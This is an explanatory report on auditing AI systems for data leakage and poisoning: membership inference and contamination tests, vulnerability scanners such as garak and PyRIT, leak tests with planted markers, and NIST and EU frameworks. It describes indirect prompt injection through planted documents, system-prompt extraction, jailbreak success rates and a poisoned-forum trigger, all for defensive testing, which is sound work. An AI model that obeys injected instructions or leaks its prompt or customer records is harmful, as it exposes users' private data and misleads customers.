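**Privacy Meter**, from the National University of Singapore, can train the reference models itself. One of its scripts trains a model to 94% accuracy on CIFAR-10 in about seven seconds on a single A100 GPU, so 256 reference models would take around half an hour. To test a model from elsewhere, the user has to arrange the files in the tool's own format, according to Ecosyste.ms' *privacy-meter*. The tool can also test whether the training data contained something close to a given record, and estimate how much of a dataset the developer used. As of September 2025, Ecosyste.ms listed the code's last change as April 2025.

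Meta's **PrivacyGuard** separates attacks from analysis, so a tester can try a different threshold without retraining the reference models (Melis, Grange and colleagues, *PrivacyGuard*, 2025). In the paper's CIFAR-10 example with seven reference models, the full version of LiRA had an AUC of 0.61 and the offline version 0.53. RMIA, a newer attack designed to need fewer reference models, reached 0.57 with three.

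PrivacyGuard calculates its "empirical epsilon" by estimating ε at up to 396 thresholds, computing a 95% confidence interval for each, and taking the highest upper end. This number tends to be too high, so it isn't a reliable lower bound. For RMIA with its default settings, the interval at a true positive rate of 1% ran from −0.75 to 1.76. An auditor who used the lower end would conclude that this test had not shown any leakage.

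PrivacyGuard can also audit a model from a single training run. The developer prepares many canaries and flips a coin to decide whether to include each one. After training, the auditor guesses which canaries were included and may skip the uncertain ones. If δ is zero, the chance of a correct guess is at most e^ε / (1 + e^ε), which is 73% for an ε of 1. An auditor who gets 90 of 100 guesses right can therefore say with 95% confidence that ε is at least about 1.6. PrivacyGuard uses a refinement of this calculation that gives tighter bounds. The *PrivacyGuard* page on PyPI lists version 0.0.2, so a company that builds an audit on the tool should record which version it used.

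AI Sweden, a national research center, built **LeakPro** with partners including AstraZeneca and Sahlgrenska University Hospital in response to a problem in Swedish healthcare. According to the center's *LeakPro enables collaboration around sensitive data*, Sweden's privacy regulator concluded that nobody could assess how likely a model trained on personal data was to leak it. The model therefore had to count as personal data, which makes it difficult for hospitals to share such models.

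Besides membership inference, LeakPro tries to reconstruct training data from a model, or from the updates that participants exchange in federated learning, where several organizations train one model without pooling their data. It also tests whether synthetic records reveal the real records they are based on. Ecosyste.ms' *LeakPro* lists examples with hospital stays, text, surveillance images and molecules. The tool gives its simulated attacker more information than a real one would usually have, to allow for better attacks in the future. This makes a good result more reassuring, but the measured leakage is still a lower bound.

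The first phase of LeakPro focused on classifiers, synthetic data and federated learning. Brannvall reports in *News & Updates* that the second phase will add generative language models and audits for regulatory compliance. Vinnova's *LEAKPRO II* lists the second phase as running from November 2025 to November 2027.

### Why language models are harder to test

An image classifier may be trained on the same data 50 times, while an LLM is often trained on most of its pretraining data only once, which leaves a much weaker trace. Preparing reference models also takes a lot of computing time. In *Order of Magnitude Speedups for LLM Membership Inference* (2024), preparing eight reference models with 2.8 billion weights each took 110 hours.

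It is also less clear what counts as a member. A news article may be missing from the training data while pages from other websites in the data contain its quotations and half its paragraphs. Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *OLMo-Detect* when they looked for text that the OLMo 2 models had not been trained on. They rejected a candidate if at least 20% of its 13-token sequences appeared anywhere in the training data. For arXiv papers and for a collection of mathematical proofs and code, no candidates passed.

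Researchers developed attacks that need less compute because they use only the model under test, without reference models. Many of these appeared successful, with AUCs around 0.8, but often because the test sets were flawed. WikiMIA, a widely used test set, takes its members from before 2017 and its non-members from after 2023. A program could do well on such a set without running the model, by labeling every text that mentions 2024 as a non-member.

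Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues note in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025) that in controlled tests, attacks that need less compute often barely beat random guessing. A tester can check whether a test set is suitable by training a simple classifier on the words in the texts. If the classifier can separate members from non-members without access to the model, the test set is unsuitable.

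The problem still affects new results. In *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation*, Niu, Ge and Huang (2026) tested commercial models that return only text. Their method repeatedly asks the model for the next word and estimates each word's probability from how often the model produces that word or a similar one. Across GPT-5-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 4.5 Haiku, it found 42% of members at a false positive rate of 5%.

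That would be impressive, but the test set for these models, WikiMIA-25, belongs to the WikiMIA family, whose earlier versions separate members from non-members by date. The test set also had only 120 non-members, so a 5% false positive rate is about six texts. The method is also slow because it takes ten samples for each word in each of three contexts, or almost 1,000 queries for a 32-word text.

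### A strong attack on 4,000 models

The low-compute attacks might fail because they use too little compute, or because LLM outputs reveal little about membership. To find out which, Hayes and colleagues ran LiRA at a larger scale than anyone had before. They trained more than 4,000 language models with 10 million to 1 billion weights on web text from C4. Each attack used 128 reference models, since doubling that number barely helped.

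LiRA beat random guessing, but not by much. For models trained in the usual way, with one pass over about 20 tokens per weight, its AUC ranged from 0.55 to 0.70. The model with 85 million weights was the easiest to attack and the one with a billion was among the hardest, but the larger models had also trained on more text. When every size trained on the same amount, the larger models were easier to attack.

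Records were clearly easier to detect when a model had trained on them more than once. A model with 44 million weights had an AUC of 0.62 after one pass over its data. Training it for two passes over half the data, which kept the total amount of training the same, raised the AUC to 0.74. In another model, the AUC rose from 0.57 after one pass to 0.80 after ten. A company that fine-tunes a model for several passes on 10,000 customer emails should therefore expect a higher risk than the one-pass results suggest.

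Of the 1,000 texts that LiRA ranked as most likely to be members in one model, 713 were members, compared with about 500 expected by chance. Hayes and colleagues couldn't extract any of them in a realistic number of attempts. Even the easiest to extract would have needed about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of appearing. So a model can pass an extraction test and still reveal membership. Many membership predictions for individual texts also changed with the random seed, which is another reason not to rely on a single run.

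The largest model in the study was small by current standards. OLMo-Detect covers models with up to 32 billion weights, but only with attacks that need no reference models.

### The OLMo-Detect benchmark

Shi and colleagues released OLMo-Detect in October 2026. They built it on OLMo 2 because all of its training data is public, including the data for the later stages of training. For each of nine kinds of text, they chose members that matched the non-members in length and vocabulary and, where they could measure them, in date and quality. A classifier that saw only the words then did about as well as chance at telling members from non-members, with an AUC between 0.48 and 0.52.

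The best of 18 methods had an average AUC of 0.68, so it ranked a member above a non-member 68% of the time. Zlib, one of the oldest and simplest methods, reached this score. It compares the model's loss on a text with the text's size after ordinary file compression, which corrects for repetitive text that any model would predict easily. A method that learned from labeled examples did equally well, but its AUC fell to 0.61 on kinds of text it hadn't trained on.

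The average hides large differences between kinds of text. The table shows the average AUC of the eight better methods:

| Training text | AUC |
|---|---|
| Academic papers | 0.50 |
| Python code | 0.59 |
| Stack Overflow questions and answers | 0.61 |
| Web pages | 0.62 |
| GSM8K school math problems | 0.88 |
| GSM8K problems in the final stage of training | 0.90 |

Mathematical content alone doesn't explain the high scores, because math questions from an online forum reached only 0.61. Repetition doesn't fully explain them either, since the web pages appeared nine times on average and the GSM8K problems at most six times. The high scores are still encouraging for contamination testing, because GSM8K is a benchmark. With OLMo 2 32B, Zlib separated GSM8K's training problems from unseen ones almost perfectly.

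Shi and colleagues also made a version of the benchmark without the matching. As they expected, AUCs changed, some by as much as 0.42, but they did not always rise. On one collection of math web pages, the AUC of the plain likelihood test rose by 0.29 and that of Zlib fell by 0.31. A badly matched test set can therefore make a method look either better or worse than it is.

### A competition on code models

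*The Poisoned Chalice of LLM Evaluation Report* (Katzy, Al-Kaswan et al., 2026) describes a competition to identify code files that a model had trained on. Participants developed their methods on StarCoder2, and the organizers then also tested them on Mellum, a model kept secret until the end. The participants could inspect the models' internal activations, unlike users of a commercial service.

The winner, SERSEM, gives less weight to predictable syntax and more to comments, long names and notes such as "TODO". It also examines the model's activations. Its AUC was 0.77 on StarCoder2-3B and 0.75 on Mellum. The other submission and the three baseline methods scored between 0.56 and 0.61.

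SERSEM's lead may be partly due to the test set. The members and non-members came from different collections of code. To remove obvious differences, the organizers trained a classifier on the words in each file and kept only the files it misclassified. But this can create a reversed pattern, in which members look like typical non-members and vice versa. A method trained on labeled examples could learn that pattern, and testing on the Mellum files would not reveal this because the organizers built that set in the same way. Training a new words-only classifier on the final files would show how much of a pattern remained.

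Katzy and colleagues point out that even with an AUC of 0.77, someone who wants to be nearly certain about each flagged file will find only a small share of the files used in training. Removing every contaminated file from a benchmark would also mean throwing away many clean ones.

### Finding contamination without the training data

Most commercial developers keep their training data secret, so outsiders can't search it for test questions and have to look for traces in the model's behavior.

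One kind of test uses the order of answer options. A model that has memorized a multiple-choice question should assign the highest probability to the options in their published order. With four options there are 24 possible orders, so the published one would rank first about 4% of the time by chance. However, some orders are natural, so most models will assign a higher probability to "10, 20, 30, 40" than to "30, 10, 40, 20" even if they were never trained on the question.

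The same idea works for a whole benchmark. The tester measures the probability the model assigns to the file of questions in its published order, then repeats this with 99 random orders. If the order of the questions is arbitrary and the model wasn't trained on the file, the published order has a 1% chance of scoring higher than all the others. This test doesn't need unseen questions for comparison, but it can fail if the developer shuffled the questions before training.

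Likelihood tests instead check whether the model predicts the benchmark questions suspiciously well. They are weak on a single question but much stronger on many. If the scores of seen and unseen questions follow normal curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.68 means the averages differ by about two-thirds of a standard deviation. With 100 questions of each kind, that difference is nearly five times its standard error, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. The difficulty is finding 100 unseen questions that match the benchmark in style, subject and date.

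### Planting contamination to compare detectors

To find out which tests work, Hidayat, Al Kautsar and colleagues (2025, *Simulating Training Data Leakage in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for LLM Evaluation*) contaminated models on purpose. For each of four models, they chose 600 questions from a benchmark, all of which the model had answered wrongly and were unusually hard for it to predict. They trained the model on 300 of these questions, then used the tests to try to tell those 300 from the rest. They did this with MMLU and with HellaSwag, in which the model picks the most sensible continuation of a short text.

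They compared these methods:

- **Shortened question:** Show only the last seven words of the question, and flag it if the model still picks the right answer.
- **All orders:** Flag the question if the published order of the options is the likeliest of all 24.
- **Pairs:** Do the same with only two options at a time, which needs 12 comparisons instead of 24.
- **Writing the options:** Ask the model to write the answer options itself, and flag the question if it reproduces at least one of the four.

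The table gives the range of F1 scores across the four models. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged questions that are contaminated) and recall (the share of contaminated questions that the method flags).

| Method | MMLU | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|
| Shortened question | 51–69% | 61–71% |
| All orders | 79–85% | 78–96% |
| Pairs | 83–87% | 88–97% |
| Writing the options | 82–88% | 96–100% |
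| Flagging every question | 67% | 67% |

The last row is a simple calculation, because half of the questions were contaminated. It shows that the shortened-question method is nearly worthless. The option-writing method worked best overall and needs no token probabilities, so a tester can use it on a commercial model.

The scores are probably too optimistic for real models. Hidayat and colleagues trained for ten passes on just 300 questions, which leaves a far stronger trace than one copy of a benchmark among trillions of tokens. They also left out questions that the models could easily predict, which are the most likely to cause false alarms. When they applied the best method to the full MMLU, it flagged 35% of the questions for DeepSeek. Some of these may have options that a good model can guess, such as the four seasons, so DeepSeek didn't necessarily train on all of them.

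### Detecting contaminated code benchmarks

Coding benchmarks offer an extra clue, which is whether the model's program passes the tests. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Keep Evaluation Fair*, use it in a method called CGMIA:

1. Fine-tune a reference model on half of the benchmark, so that its members and non-members are known.
2. Have it solve every problem, and record how similar each program is to the official solution, how many tests it passes and how predictable its text is. A separate model also turns both programs into lists of numbers that represent their meaning.
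3. Train a classifier to tell the two halves apart from these measurements.
4. Have the suspect model solve the same problems, and apply the classifier to its answers.

The method needs token probabilities, but not the suspect model's weights. For each of four models with 1.3 to 3 billion parameters, its average AUC across eight benchmarks was 0.09 to 0.13 higher than the best competing method's.

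Zhao and colleagues also tested CGMIA on a real case of contamination. Earlier research had found 108 problems from the APPS benchmark in the training data of StarCoder-7B, which scored 4.9 times higher on them than on problems without confirmed contamination. CGMIA identified over 65% of the 108. This result is useful because nobody planted the problems for the experiment, but the 65% figure does not measure how many clean problems the method would flag.

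False alarms could be a bigger problem with stronger models. A correct program from StarCoder-7B was suspicious because the model failed most of the other problems. The best current models solve many such problems without having seen them, and their program for a short task may closely resemble the official solution simply because there are few good ways to write it. A tester can estimate the false positive rate by running the method on problems written after the model's release. These problems have to be as difficult as the old ones, or the comparison will have the same kind of mismatch as WikiMIA.

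## Testing applications for data leaks and planted documents

A model can reveal a customer's record that it never trained on if an application includes the record in the model's input. A support chatbot usually adds a system prompt, a block of standing instructions, to every conversation. It may also look up orders in a customer database and search a document store for passages that help answer the question. Tests of the training data or the model's weights don't cover these inputs.

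### Leaks and poisoning without changes to the weights

A chatbot can repeat its system prompt, including any password or discount code that a developer put there. It can fetch the wrong customer's record. Its document search may ignore the access rights of the original files, so that everyone can search a salary list that only managers can open.

Poisoning the documents an application reads is easier than poisoning a model's training data. Anyone who can edit a company wiki or comment on a support ticket can add a false statement, and the chatbot may repeat it minutes later. They can also hide instructions in the document, an attack called indirect prompt injection. Deleting the document should end the problem, whereas a backdoor in the model's weights is hard to remove.

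Many developers try to prevent leaks by telling the model in the system prompt what to keep secret. OWASP warns that injected instructions can bypass such rules, so the software around the model has to enforce the limits.

### How garak scans a model

A query-based scanner needs no access to the weights. It sends inputs and judges the replies, and NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner* describes how the company's free tool does this:

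1. A generator connects garak to the target, which can be a bare model or the web address of a finished application.
2. A probe sends prompts designed to cause one kind of failure. There are more than 190 probes.
3. A detector checks each reply for that failure.
4. An evaluator adds up the results for the report. A separate "hit log" lists every attempt that counted as a failure.

Some detectors look for keywords, and others are small machine learning models trained to recognize one kind of output. Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues (2024) admit in *garak* that keyword detectors find only the failures their designers already knew about.

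By default, garak collects five replies to each prompt. A probe with 168 prompts produces 840 replies, and a result of 800/840 means that 40 replies, or 4.8%, failed the test. Those failures could come from 40 prompts that each succeeded once, or from eight prompts that succeeded every time. An attacker who can retry would find 40 working prompts in the first case and eight in the second. garak's *Reporting* describes a score called hit@5, the share of prompts that succeed at least once in five tries. It would be 24% in the first case and 4.8% in the second.

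The report also grades the target against other recently tested systems. An above-average grade is weak evidence that a chatbot is safe to use with customer records, since the average system may leak too.

One group of garak's probes tries to extract the system prompt. Others look for text that the model memorized in training. But no ready-made probe covers the records a particular company has to protect, so the tester has to write a probe and a detector for those. The tester should also connect garak to the whole application, because testing the model alone leaves out the filters and permission checks that apply to real users.

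### PyRIT, Promptfoo, Inspect and Project Moonshot

Four other free tools send inputs and score replies, but they differ in how much the tester has to write.

| Tool | Developer | License | How a test works |
|---|---|---|---|
| garak | NVIDIA | Apache 2.0 | Ready-made probes and detectors |
| PyRIT | Microsoft | MIT | Conversations in which one model attacks and another judges |
| Promptfoo | Promptfoo, which OpenAI agreed to buy | MIT for most of the code | A configuration file that lists prompts and targets |
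| Inspect | UK AI Security Institute | MIT | A Python task with a dataset, a solver and a scorer |
| Project Moonshot | AI Verify Foundation, Singapore | Apache 2.0 | Benchmarks and manual attacks through a web interface |

**PyRIT** is strongest at long conversations. An attacking model writes a message, the target replies, and a judging model decides whether the attack has succeeded or should continue. Microsoft's *PyRIT* says the toolkit now also includes a command-line scanner and a graphical interface. According to Rubinlake's *PyRIT Valuta*, version 1.0.0 came out in July 2026 with some techniques taken from garak, and version 1.1.0 followed on September 4.

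**Promptfoo** keeps its tests in a configuration file, so they are easy to rerun whenever the application changes. Security Boulevard's *OpenAI Acquires Security Startup Promptfoo to Fortify AI Agents* (2026) reported its sale to OpenAI in March. Webster and D'Angelo, in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI*, promised that the tool would remain open source. OpenAI plans to build the technology into Frontier, its platform for AI agents. After the sale, Promptfoo will belong to a company that sells the kind of models it tests, but users can check the code for bias, except for any parts that are still proprietary.

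**Inspect** is a general framework for evaluating models. Its solver can be a single question or an agent that uses tools in an isolated environment, and its scorer can be a text search, a judging model or the tester's own code. This flexibility suits a tester who wants to check a company's own records.

**Project Moonshot** requires less work from the user. Testers can pick prepared sets of questions, or type a prompt and compare several models' replies side by side. Inspect and Moonshot were both released in May 2024, and a company should check when the latest version came out before building on either.

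### A test with fake customer records

The most important leak test for a support chatbot requires records that the tester can recognize with certainty, but not a large library of attacks.

1. Set up a copy of the application with the real search, filters and permissions. Add 30 fake customers, and put a different random marker of ten letters and digits in each field that matters, such as the address and the account notes.
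2. Log in as each fake customer and ask for that customer's own record. If the marker doesn't come back, the test could not have detected a leak of that record either.
3. Log in as someone else and ask for each of the 30 records in ten different ways, which makes 300 attempts. Start a new conversation each time.
4. Search every reply for the markers. Also save what the application's search returned before the model saw it.

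The requests must not contain the markers, or the model could copy them. A chatbot has almost no chance of guessing a marker, since there are 3.7 quadrillion possible ones. Less specific searches cause more false alarms. In OWASP's example, a search that detects leaked phone numbers by looking for any series of digits would also flag a date or a price.

A marker search can still miss leaks. The model may put spaces between the marker's characters, so the program should ignore spaces, punctuation and capitalization. The model may also paraphrase a private note, which only a person or a judging model would detect.

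The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Record requested | Attempts | Search returned the record | Reply contained a marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's own | 30 | 30 | 29 |
| Another customer's | 300 | 24 | 0 |

The search returned another customer's record in 24 attempts (8%), and the only safeguard was that the model left the record out of its replies. A tester who read only those replies would report no leaks. OWASP counts this as a failure because the record had already reached a place it should not. The search software should check the user's permissions before it returns anything. Developers can test that check automatically after every update, without running a model.

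The same method can test for leaks of the system prompt. The tester adds a random marker to the instructions and counts how often it appears in the replies. A model can also paraphrase its instructions without repeating the marker, so the tester should compare some replies with the prompt by hand.

### Zero leaks in 300 attempts

Finding no leaks in a test doesn't show that the true leak rate is zero, and the same applies to false alarms from a backdoor scanner. The rule of three gives an approximate upper limit on the rate at the 95% confidence level. After *n* attempts without a leak, the limit is about 3/*n*, which is about 1% for 300 attempts.

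A rate of 1% would be far too high for a public chatbot, because an attacker who made 300 attempts of the same kind would have a 95% chance of getting at least one record.

The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent. In the example, the tester used only ten ways of asking. If success depended entirely on the wording, asking about 30 different customers would add no information. The test would amount to ten attempts, and the upper limit would be 26%. New wordings usually add more information than repeats of old ones, although repeats still matter because a model's replies vary.

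### Planting a false document

A similar test measures how easily someone could poison the document store. Suppose a company sells a kettle with a 24-month warranty. The tester makes a copy of the system and adds a document that lists the warranty as 37 months. The false claim is harmless, and the unusual number is easy to find in an answer.

OWASP recommends adding the planted document through the route an attacker would use, such as a wiki edit or a file upload. The tester should first check whether the search returns the document, and then whether the model's answer relies on it. Pasting the text straight into the model's input would skip the first check.

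The tester asks the same 200 warranty questions before and after adding the document, along with 200 questions on other subjects. These results are invented:

| Questions | Asked | Search returned the false document | Answer gave 37 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warranty, before | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| Warranty, after | 200 | 120 | 45 |
| Other subjects, after | 200 | 6 | 0 |

The search returned the document for 120 of the 200 warranty questions, or 60%. The model gave the false answer in 45 of those 120 cases, or 37.5%. Multiplying the two rates gives the overall effect, 22.5% of all the warranty questions.

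Reporting both rates helps the company choose the right fix. If the search nearly always returns the false document, the company could restrict who can add documents or rank official ones higher. If the model usually repeats whatever the search returns, the company could make it point out conflicts between sources. The tester should also count answers that changed in other ways, such as when a chatbot that used to answer "24 months" now says it isn't sure.

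The copy needs a realistic number of documents, because the false one would come up far more often in a store of five than in a store of 50,000. The tester should also try different versions of the false document, since an attacker might bury the claim in a long text about something else or label the document as coming from the legal department. To test for indirect prompt injection, the tester can replace the claim with a harmless instruction, such as one to add a made-up word to the answer.

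Finally, the tester deletes the document and asks the questions again. If some answers still give 37 months, the search index or a cache has kept a copy. A company with this fault would also have trouble removing a real customer's data on request.

### Wrong verdicts from detectors

Markers make it easy to tell whether a test found a leak. Most scanner probes have no marker, so their results depend on detectors, which are often wrong.

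Brokman, Hofman and colleagues (2024), in *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners*, tested garak, PyRIT and two other scanners, Giskard and Meta's CyberSecEval, on four language models. They labeled more than 1,000 replies by hand and compared their labels with the scanners' verdicts. In the worst case, garak's detectors had a 37% error rate in recognizing successful attacks. The individual mistakes were often simple:

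- A garak detector missed a success because the model left out a colon after a name.
- A Giskard detector took the word "unethical" as a sign of refusal, when the model had just said that it was willing to produce unethical content.
- PyRIT's judging model saw a reply that contained both a refusal and harmful advice, and counted it as a refusal.

Those results are for versions from 2024, but a newer study found similar problems. In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) ran 25 types of garak attack on three models and scored the replies with both garak's own detectors and a judging model, Grok 4.1. The two methods disagreed on more than 5% of the replies for 22 of the 25 types, and on more than half for six of those. The attack success rate for those six types therefore depended mostly on which method was used.

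A third model, GPT-5.2, then provided reference verdicts for the 22 types. Two of the types test for data leakage. "Leak Replay" asks the model to complete known texts, and "Divergence" gives it a repetitive task to see whether it drifts into other text, possibly from its training data. The table shows how often each judge agreed with the reference:

| Attack type | garak's detectors | GPT-4o | Phi-4 | Grok 4.1 |
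|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leak Replay | 88% | 61% | 57% | 79% |
| Divergence | 37% | 98% | 76% | 100% |
| All 22 types | 72% | 85% | 82% | 89% |

AI judges did better overall, but string matching beat all three of them on Leak Replay, probably because it compares the reply with the expected text, while a judge given only the prompt and the reply has to rely on its own memory of the passage. The reference model also lacked the expected text, so string matching may be even more accurate than its 88% score. Replacing every detector with an AI judge would therefore make this leak test worse. Erez and colleagues got their highest accuracy, 89.9%, by replacing 17 of the 22 detectors and keeping the rest.

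### Measuring an AI judge's error rate

An AI judge has the same problem with false alarms as a backdoor scanner. When leaks are rare, false alarms inflate the reported leak rate. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 replies contain a leak, and the judge flags 90% of the leaks and 5% of the harmless replies. It will flag 9 real leaks and about 50 harmless replies, so the report will show a leak rate of 5.9%, almost six times the true rate of 1%.

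A tester who knows the judge's error rates can correct for them:

true rate = (reported rate − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate)

In this example, the formula gives (5.85% − 5%) / (90% − 5%) = 1%. But the correction requires accurate error rates. If the tester believed the false positive rate was 4%, the formula would give 2.2%, more than double the right answer. When leaks are rare, it is better for a person to read every flagged reply, and here there are only about 59.

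To estimate how many leaks the judge missed, people have to label replies without seeing the judge's verdict, including some replies with known leaks. The tester could use the fake customer records to produce replies that reveal private notes in different words, then count how many the judge detects. Error rates from one kind of test don't carry over to another, as the results for Leak Replay and Divergence show.

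Even the reference model in the study by Erez and colleagues agreed with one of the researchers on only 93% of 200 replies. It wrongly counted 10 replies as successful attacks and missed 4 real successes, so it overstated the success rate by 3 percentage points. An error of that size hardly matters when distinguishing a 30% success rate from a 60% one, but it is too large for measuring a leak rate of 1%.

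Developers have started to publish such figures. garak's *Detector Quality Metrics* explains how its detectors are compared with labeled replies and shows a results file from January 2026 that covers 38 detectors. When these figures are available, garak uses them to adjust the uncertainty range around an attack success rate. Otherwise, it calculates the range as if the detector made no errors, so a narrow range in the report can give readers false confidence.

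### Disagreement between tools

Two scanners can also give different results because they send different prompts. Brokman and colleagues grouped each tool's attacks into categories, one of which was jailbreaks, prompts that try to make a model ignore its safety rules. These are the success rates that the four scanners reported for jailbreaks on the same model, GPT-4o:

| Scanner | Prompts | Reported success rate |
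|---|---|---|
| garak | 802 | 55% |
| CyberSecEval | 251 | 49% |
| PyRIT | 310 | 9% |
| Giskard | 90 | 8% |

These numbers don't establish a single jailbreak rate for GPT-4o. Promptfoo's *Why Attack Success Rate (ASR) Isn't Comparable Across Jailbreak Papers* notes that different definitions of an attempt and of success can change the result by 50 percentage points or more. A company that wants to know whether its chatbot has improved should therefore compare results from the same tool, version and settings.

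Using the same definition of success for every tool removes much of the disagreement. In *GreyZone*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave PyRIT, Promptfoo, Dreadnode and DeepTeam the same 46 goals in ten real agent applications. The goals included leaking private data and making unauthorized payments. The researchers checked what had happened, for example by searching outgoing messages for the protected values, instead of relying on the tools' own verdicts.

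Each tool tried each of the 46 goals three times. PyRIT, Promptfoo and Dreadnode each succeeded in 35 of 138 runs (25.4%), and DeepTeam succeeded in 29 (21.0%). All four tools achieved the same 12 goals. No single tool achieved more than 15, and together they achieved 18, so using several tools added a little coverage but still left 28 goals unachieved.

The applications may still be vulnerable on the 28 goals that no tool reached. Each tool could make at most ten attempts per run in a conversation, and only one when it had to plant text for the agent to find. Different settings might have produced more successes. The applications ran on two small models, GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, so the rates may differ for stronger models.

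Chance also affected the results. For four of the 18 goals, only one tool succeeded, and in only one of its three runs. One of these goals was to leak a confidential memo held by a second agent. PyRIT succeeded once and Promptfoo failed all three times, yet a case study in the same paper describes a Promptfoo run that obtained all three protected facts from the memo. The settings may have differed, but three failures would not be surprising even for an attack that often works, since zero successes in three runs is compatible with a true success rate of up to 63%.

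## What risk management frameworks ask of data tests

A scanner can report that 25% of its attacks worked, but people have to decide whether that rate is acceptable, who can stop a release, and what to fix. Risk management frameworks organize these decisions. The EU AI Act is a law, and regulators can fine companies that break it, but NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 and the data security guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA are voluntary. Testers often use OWASP's and MITRE's published lists of known problems as checklists.

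### One poisoned dataset in the NIST framework

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) divides risk management into four functions called Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. The example of the company that fine-tunes a support chatbot on 10,000 public forum posts shows how they fit together. Suppose a search for repeated phrases finds 40 posts from new accounts, all telling customers who see the error code E-417 to call a phone number that isn't the company's. The code would make a good trigger because customers will type it without the attacker's help.

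Govern covers the rules and responsibilities for all of a company's AI systems. The company should have settled these before anyone found the posts. In this example, the head of security sets the risk limits, and the product manager can't overrule them to meet a launch date.

Under Map, the team documents the system and what could go wrong. It notes that anyone can post on the forum, that customers trust phone numbers from the chatbot, and that a caller could lose money to a scammer. NIST also puts the company's written risk tolerance under Map. The head of security decides that testers must be 95% confident that the false number appears in no more than 1% of replies to questions containing the code.

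The tests belong to the Measure function. The testers train one model on all the posts and another without the 40 suspicious ones, then ask each model 300 questions that contain the code. In this invented case, the first model gives the false number in 213 replies (71%) and the second in none. Both answer 91% of ordinary questions correctly. By the rule of three, zero in 300 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1%, so the second model just meets the limit. With only 100 questions, zero would have been compatible with a rate of up to about 3%, and the same model would have failed.

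NIST also wants people who didn't build the system to help assess it, and it wants teams to document the risks they can't measure. In this case, the team would note that other posts may contain a trigger with no repeated phrase.

In Manage, the company acts on the results. NIST's options are to mitigate, transfer, avoid or accept a risk. The company could avoid the risk by not training on forum posts. Instead, the head of security approves the model trained without the 40 posts, blocks the accounts, and has a moderator read new posts before they enter the training data. The company also sets up an alert for any reply with a phone number that isn't on its official list. If the alert goes off, the team returns to Map.

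Software did the work only in the Measure function. Dioptra could have queued the training runs and stored the results, but a person had to set the 1% limit. NIST doesn't supply such limits because its framework leaves risk tolerance to each organization. A bank might choose a stricter limit, such as 0.1%.

NIST is revising the framework. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told the agency to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. These changes shouldn't affect tests for poisoning or leakage much, although the passages on harmful bias could change. NIST is also writing a companion document on AI and cybersecurity, the Cyber AI Profile. NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026) reports more than 1,400 comments on the preliminary draft of December 2025.

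### How to build a test plan with AI 200-2

The risk framework calls for "test, evaluation, verification, and validation", or TEVV, but doesn't specify how to design it. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*, a draft NIST published on August 7, 2026 as AI 200-2, describes how an organization can build its own assessment, which NIST calls a TEVV-Athlon. The assessment consists of Events and Tools, which produce data on Blocks related to whatever the organization wants to measure. For a support chatbot, an Event might be an afternoon in which ten employees try to obtain another customer's address. A Tool might be the program that searches the replies for hidden markers.

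The method has four stages, which Marks (2026), in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, lists by name. The chatbot test with fake customer records would fit them roughly like this:

1. **Articulate and organize.** The company states what it needs to know, which is whether one customer can get another's record.
2. **Define and construct.** The testers create 30 fake customers with random markers, write the requests, and set a limit.
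3. **Apply and measure.** They make the 300 attempts and count the markers in the replies and in the search results.
4. **Synthesize and interrogate.** They ask what the numbers support. In the earlier example, no reply leaked a marker but the search still returned other customers' records, so a team that skipped this stage could report a pass.

According to Marks, the draft recommends combining several kinds of evaluation, including tests under real-world conditions, because a system that scores well on a benchmark may not perform well in actual use. The draft contains no standard list of tests that every system must pass.

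An earlier NIST pilot, ARIA 0.1, illustrates why the combination matters. NIST (2025) tested applications with fixed prompts, with red-teamers who tried to break the rules, and with people who used the applications normally. In one task, applications had to discuss television series without revealing spoilers, which stood in for private or proprietary information. NIST also counted withholding permitted information as a violation, so an application couldn't do well by refusing everything.

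On a scale where 10 is the highest risk, this application scored 2.29 with fixed prompts, 3.55 with red-teamers and 4.29 with ordinary users. A company that used only fixed prompts would have seen only the lowest score. For a meal planner, the order was reversed, with scores of 6.30 with fixed prompts, 3.39 with red-teamers and 2.80 with ordinary users. In the published examples, the overall score equals the worst of the three, so a good result in one kind of test can't offset a bad one in another.

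These scores depend heavily on human judgment. In 111 of 964 risk annotations, annotators couldn't determine whether the application had broken a rule. Each published example also covers only one application on one task, so the numbers don't show which kind of testing works best in general.

The comment period on AI 200-2 closed on October 6, 2026. NIST doesn't appear to have published a final version or a response to the comments since. The final version may well have a different name. On September 29, President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", though the order leaves existing legal definitions unchanged for now, according to Dickey in *AI by any other name?*. The new draft of NIST's attack taxonomy is already called SP 2400-102 instead of AI 100-2. The risk framework still had its old name on September 30, when NIST last updated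 its overview page, *Super intelligence*.

A separate NIST project could turn this kind of guidance into an international standard. NIST has outlined a high-level standard on TEVV and proposed to write a first draft, then hand it to the usual standards committees. That draft isn't expected to prescribe particular methods either, since they are changing too fast.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act's main duties on data and security are in Articles 10 and 15. Both articles apply to high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan, and to AI safety components in products such as medical devices. A chatbot that answers product questions normally isn't high-risk, so these articles don't cover it, though data protection law still does.

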